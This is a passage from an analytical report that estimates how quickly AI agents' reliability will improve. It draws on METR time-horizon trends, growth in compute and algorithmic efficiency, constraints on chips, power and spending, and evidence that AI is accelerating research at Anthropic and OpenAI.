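Going from 50% to 80% success adds only 0.4 nines. Kwa and colleagues could not confidently measure time horizons even at 95%. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, and very short ones, for which reliable human times are hard to obtain. A few broken tasks would also distort the result. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend because the 50% and 80% trends have been so similar. That argument is weaker if the two really diverged in 2026.

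The choice of curve matters far more at 99% than at 80%. For an agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours, the 99% horizon is 35 minutes under constant risk, about 8 minutes on METR's curve with β = 0.8, and 15 seconds with β = 0.5. Testing agents directly on short tasks could show which curve is closest. To show 99% success at a single task length, an agent would have to complete about 300 different tasks without a failure, but METR's estimates for most of 2026 relied on a suite of 228 tasks spread over all lengths.

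## How many nines per year would future compute growth deliver?

If effective compute keeps growing about 15-fold a year, the exponents measured on benchmarks imply one nine every two to seven years. Limits on chips, power or money would make each nine take longer, and if growth gradually stops, few more nines would follow. But the recent growth in agents' time horizons implies about one nine a year, more than twice the fastest rate implied by the benchmarks. Researchers disagree about why AI is improving so quickly.

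### Current growth rates

The training compute of leading language models has grown 5-fold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026. The 90% confidence interval is 4- to 6-fold, so the 4-fold rate that Ord cited is at the bottom of the range. Developers have used more chips at once and trained for longer. Their chips have also come to do more computation per dollar, so training costs have risen more slowly than compute, at about 3.5-fold a year.

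The other part of effective compute, the gain from better algorithms and data, is harder to estimate. *Algorithmic progress in language models* estimates that required compute halves every 8 months, which is a 2.8-fold gain a year (confidence interval 1.8- to 5.3-fold). *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists two similar estimates, 3-fold a year from Gundlach and colleagues and a guess of about 4-fold from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because Gundlach and colleagues' figure, from *The Price of Progress* (2025), is based on the falling cost of running open models at a given benchmark score, whereas the 8-month figure concerns training.

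Other estimates are much further apart. Patel and Han's 44-fold gain over six years comes to only 1.9-fold a year, though their models were small. Epoch AI writes that the training compute needed for a given capability falls severalfold each year, possibly tenfold or more. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates 16-fold or 60-fold a year from the models that reached each capability level with the least training compute, depending on how it averages across the levels.

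The MIRI figures describe how quickly developers catch up with earlier models. One way to catch up with little compute is to train on a stronger model's answers, which doesn't help a developer who already has the strongest model. For frontier models, a 3-fold gain is a reasonable central estimate and a 10-fold gain is a high one.

### Years per nine at steady growth

If effective compute grows by a factor of g each year, each additional nine takes 1/(α · log₁₀ g) years. The table uses the older combined rate of 12-fold (4 × 3), the updated rate of 15-fold (5 × 3) and a high rate of 50-fold (5 × 10). The first two columns leave out efficiency gains.

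| Exponent α | 4-fold, compute only | 5-fold, compute only | 12-fold | 15-fold | 50-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 13.8 years | 11.9 | 7.7 | 7.1 | 4.9 |
| 0.185 | 9.0 years | 7.7 | 5.0 | 4.6 | 3.2 |
| 0.25 | 6.6 years | 5.7 | 3.7 | 3.4 | 2.4 |
| 0.375 | 4.4 years | 3.8 | 2.5 | 2.3 | 1.6 |

Updating the growth rate from 12-fold to 15-fold shortens each interval by only 8%, because the interval depends on the logarithm of the growth rate. The uncertainty about the exponent has a much larger effect, changing the interval by a factor of three.

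Maintaining the steady pace would also become very expensive. At the median benchmark exponent of 0.185, each nine takes 4.6 years. If training costs rise 3.5-fold a year, they grow about 320-fold in that time. A developer whose largest training run costs $1 billion today would pay $320 billion for the run that adds one nine and about $100 trillion for the run that adds a second. At an exponent of 0.375, the cost rises only 17-fold per nine.

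### What could slow the growth in compute

Epoch AI thinks the trends in training compute, cost and power will probably continue through 2030. Four more years of 15-fold annual growth would multiply effective compute by about 50,000 and add 0.9 nines at the median exponent, or 0.6 to 1.8 across the table's exponents. But some of the ways developers have increased compute are approaching their limits.

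Compute growth could slow soon if training runs stop getting longer. Epoch AI estimates that training runs for leading models have lengthened about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. Runs of more than about nine months are probably not worthwhile, since a developer who waits can start with better chips and methods. On current trends, runs will reach that length around 2027 (90% confidence interval 2025 to 2029). If they then stop growing and developers don't compensate, for instance by training on more chips, growth in compute would fall from 5-fold to about 3.6-fold a year.

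The supply of chips is growing more slowly than the compute in leading models. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly 6-fold in 2023. Epoch AI explains that OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute has grown faster than the world's, and much of the world's AI compute is still outside the top companies. Once those companies use most of it, the growth of their compute will depend on total chip production. If compute grows 2.5-fold a year and efficiency improves 3-fold a year, a nine takes 6.2 years at the median exponent instead of 4.6.

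Production could speed up, but capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year, and Epoch thinks a faster build-out would require dramatic economic changes.

Building data centres and supplying them with power also takes time. The largest now draw close to a gigawatt, about as much as a million US homes, and take around two years to build, so developers have to commit money now for compute they will use in 2028 or later. The largest known data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. Meta's Hyperion should have that of 3.7 million by January 2028, which means capacity at the largest site would grow about 2.2-fold a year. To keep up 5-fold growth, developers would have to spread training over several sites, use the chips more efficiently or train for longer.

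Companies also need enough revenue or investment to pay for this growth in compute. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic's compute spending is growing 4-fold a year and OpenAI's 3-fold. Four more years at Anthropic's rate would take its annual spending from about $40 billion to more than $10 trillion.

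So far, revenue has supported the growth in compute. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calculates that the combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Such fast revenue growth makes the next few increases in compute easier to finance, but revenue cannot keep growing several times faster than the economy for long.

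### If growth fades

Suppose effective compute grows 12-fold in the first year, and each year's growth, measured in orders of magnitude, is 20% smaller than the last. A 12-fold increase is 1.08 orders of magnitude, so the second year adds 0.86 (a 7.3-fold increase), the third 0.69 (4.9-fold) and so on. The total for all future years is finite:

1.08 / 0.20 = 5.4 orders of magnitude

Effective compute therefore never grows by more than a factor of about 250,000, or 5.4 orders of magnitude. Multiplying 5.4 by the exponent gives the number of nines that all future growth can add.

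| Exponent α | Nines from all future growth | Time to the first additional nine | Time to the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.65 | never | never |
| 0.185 | just under 1 | never | never |
| 0.25 | 1.35 | 6 years | never |
| 0.375 | 2.0 | 3 years | 20 years |

In the last row, the first nine arrives only about seven months later than it would with steady growth, but the second takes another 17 years. A forecaster who had seen only the first nine would have little warning that the second would take so long. The 20% decline is an assumption, and a decline of 10% a year would double all the totals.

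The calculation applies the slowdown to both compute and efficiency. A developer short of compute might still soften the slowdown by discovering better algorithms, but testing them takes compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models this dependence. It separates training compute from experiment compute and includes an algorithmic multiplier that converts training compute into effective compute. In this model, the growth rate of time horizons is proportional to the growth rate of compute.

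If that is right, slowing compute growth from 5-fold to 2.5-fold a year would reduce horizon growth by 43%. Horizons would double every 6.3 months instead of the current 3.6, and the implied time per nine would rise from 12 months to 21.

The evidence for the model comes from OpenAI's research compute and time horizons from 2018 to 2025, which both grew exponentially at nearly the same rate. Converting OpenAI's spending into operations required some guesswork about chips, prices and how fully OpenAI used the hardware. More basically, any two quantities that grow exponentially look proportional on a log chart, whether or not one causes the other. Only a change in how fast compute grows can test the causal claim, and progress at Anthropic seems to have sped up without such a change.

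### Why did OpenAI's loss start falling faster?

The lines that Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted to OpenAI's pretraining loss, leaving out the newest internal model, fall by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards. If loss follows the usual formula, these rates imply a growth rate for effective compute:

log₁₀ g = annual fall in loss / (2.3 · α · reducible loss)

The number of nines per year depends on the irreducible loss, which nobody outside OpenAI knows for this test text. The table assumes an exponent of 0.178, taken from the refit of the Chinchilla data, and a typical total loss of 0.90 before the break and 0.83 after it.

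| Assumed irreducible loss | Implied growth a year before February 2026 | Implied growth a year after |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1-fold | 2.9-fold |
| 0.3 | 1.2-fold | 5-fold |
| 0.5 | 1.4-fold | 14-fold |
| 0.7 | 1.9-fold | 850-fold |

In every row, effective compute for pretraining grew less than twofold a year before the break, far below the industry's 15-fold, so the slow period may be the anomaly rather than the fast one. Ordinary growth would explain the fast period if the irreducible loss is about 0.5, but not if it is 0.7. The growth estimates in the table are rough because the exponent comes from other models and other text, and a smaller exponent would raise all of them.

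The slow start fits gw's explanation that two years of delayed pretraining work arrived at once. gw points out that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described Spud, a model from about March 2026, as the result of two years of research. gw adds that Spud's timing matches the break in the trend. GPT-6.2 Astra came five or six months after Spud. Outside estimates put the largest training runs at three to four months, so OpenAI had time to use its spare compute for one or more larger runs. gw thinks METR should have included this explanation in its analysis.

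If gw is right, loss should soon fall more slowly, at a rate set by new compute and new research, because a backlog can be used up only once. If AI systems are making OpenAI's researchers much more productive, loss could keep falling at the new rate or faster. We can't yet distinguish these explanations because the data cover less than a year after the break.

### Faster progress at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. For the assessment, a small team spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees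 and examined internal data on benchmarks, compute and staffing.

The main measurement is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and other reasonable ways of analysing the data give 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. The earlier scores of Anthropic's models may have been too low, or Anthropic may tune its models less to benchmarks than other companies do.

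METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. If index scores rise in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute, efficiency must then have improved much faster. Doubling the pace would require effective compute to grow 225-fold a year instead of 15-fold. If training compute still grew 5-fold a year, efficiency would have to improve 45-fold a year instead of 3-fold. If the pace rose only 1.4-fold, the lower estimate, efficiency would have to improve about 9-fold a year. Even with effective compute growing 225-fold a year, each additional nine would take 2.3 years at the median exponent.

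METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but thinks other factors probably contributed in late 2025. nostalgebraist suggests another explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024. The pace of progress in OpenAI's models also doubled in mid-to-late 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models. Coding agents were still too weak then to help much with research, and Anthropic's models did not speed up at that time. Each company therefore sped up once, about a year apart, and Anthropic's acceleration may be a later instance of the same benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning.

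This alternative explains why progress across the industry did not double a second time. It also predicts that Anthropic will continue at its new pace, whereas research by increasingly capable AI should bring further acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including its estimates of algorithmic progress, so outsiders cannot check which explanation fits better.

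If METR is right, research can speed up for a while without faster growth in compute. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes this as evidence against the most extreme view of compute bottlenecks, that extra research labour barely helps. The evidence does not test the milder view that limited compute would cap progress at several times today's pace. Some algorithms may also work only at larger scales, and a halt in compute growth would then slow their discovery.

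### Why are observed nines faster than predicted?

*METR Time Horizons* reports that horizons now grow about tenfold a year, which means about one nine a year under constant risk. If effective compute grows 12-fold a year, this pace requires an exponent of 0.93, but the highest exponent in the benchmark measurements is about 0.375.

The next table gives the exponent required under different assumptions. The flat curve is METR's curve with β = 0.5, where success falls slowly as tasks get longer.

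| Horizon trend and curve | Months per nine | Exponent at 12-fold growth | At 15-fold | At 50-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest trend, constant risk | 12 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.59 |
| Latest trend, flat curve | 24 | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.29 |
| Long-run trend to 2025, constant risk | 23 | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.31 |
| Long-run trend to 2025, flat curve | 47 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.15 |

Explaining even the slower trend to 2025 requires an exponent above the measured range at 12-fold or 15-fold growth, unless the success curve is flat, so the recent acceleration explains only part of the gap. Several other explanations are possible, and they lead to different predictions.

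| Possible reason for the gap | What should happen if it is right |
|---|---|
| Efficiency improves much faster than 3-fold a year | Developers can match last year's best models with a tiny fraction of the training compute |
| Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning add gains that pretraining exponents miss | Progress is fastest where a program can check the answer, and slows when reinforcement learning already uses much of the compute |
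| Agent tasks have higher exponents than benchmark questions | Controlled training runs scored on agent tasks give exponents near 0.9 |
| AI is speeding up AI research | Progress keeps accelerating without faster growth in compute |
| Horizons overstate the gain in nines | Failure rates on short tasks fall by much less than a factor of ten a year |

Faster efficiency gains alone are unlikely to deliver one nine a year. At the median exponent, that pace requires effective compute to grow about 250,000-fold a year. If compute grows 5-fold a year, efficiency would have to improve 50,000-fold, far beyond any published estimate. At an exponent of 0.375, the required efficiency improvement falls to about 93-fold a year, which is still higher than MIRI's estimate of 60-fold but within its 80% interval of 2- to 200-fold.

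There is better evidence for the contribution of reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of progress and tested how well each curve predicted later results. On three of the measures, including METR's time horizons, the best curve had a separate trend for reasoning models, with a one-off jump and then progress two to three times as fast. All three measures are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where programs can easily check answers.

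The fourth measure, a set of machine-learning tasks called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools, a setting that recent reinforcement learning has not targeted. The lack of acceleration is what we would expect under this explanation, although the WeirdML data include only about a year of results from before reasoning models.

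Part of this speed-up may be temporary. Reinforcement learning began with a small share of training compute, so developers could increase its compute much faster than the total. Raising that share from 1% to 50% multiplies reinforcement learning compute by 50, on top of any growth in the total. After that, it can grow only about as fast as training compute overall.

Nobody has measured exponents for agent tasks in controlled training runs, so they could be higher than those for benchmark questions. The data behind *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* seem to suggest they are, because OpenAI's time horizons and research compute grew at nearly the same rate, which implies an exponent of about 1 under constant risk. But that exponent is for compute unadjusted for efficiency gains, so it includes the effect of all improvements in algorithms and training during those years. If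 efficiency also improved 3-fold a year, the exponent in effective compute would be closer to 0.5.

Two modest corrections could close most of the gap without any change in the pretraining exponents. The flat success curve would reduce the latest pace from one nine a year to half a nine. Ivanov found that about half of progress in open-weight models happens at a fixed pretraining loss. If the same share applies to nines, better pretraining contributes about a quarter of a nine a year. At 15-fold growth, that requires an exponent of 0.21, close to the benchmark median of 0.185. The close match may be luck, because the calculation combines a low value of β with a result for open-weight models.
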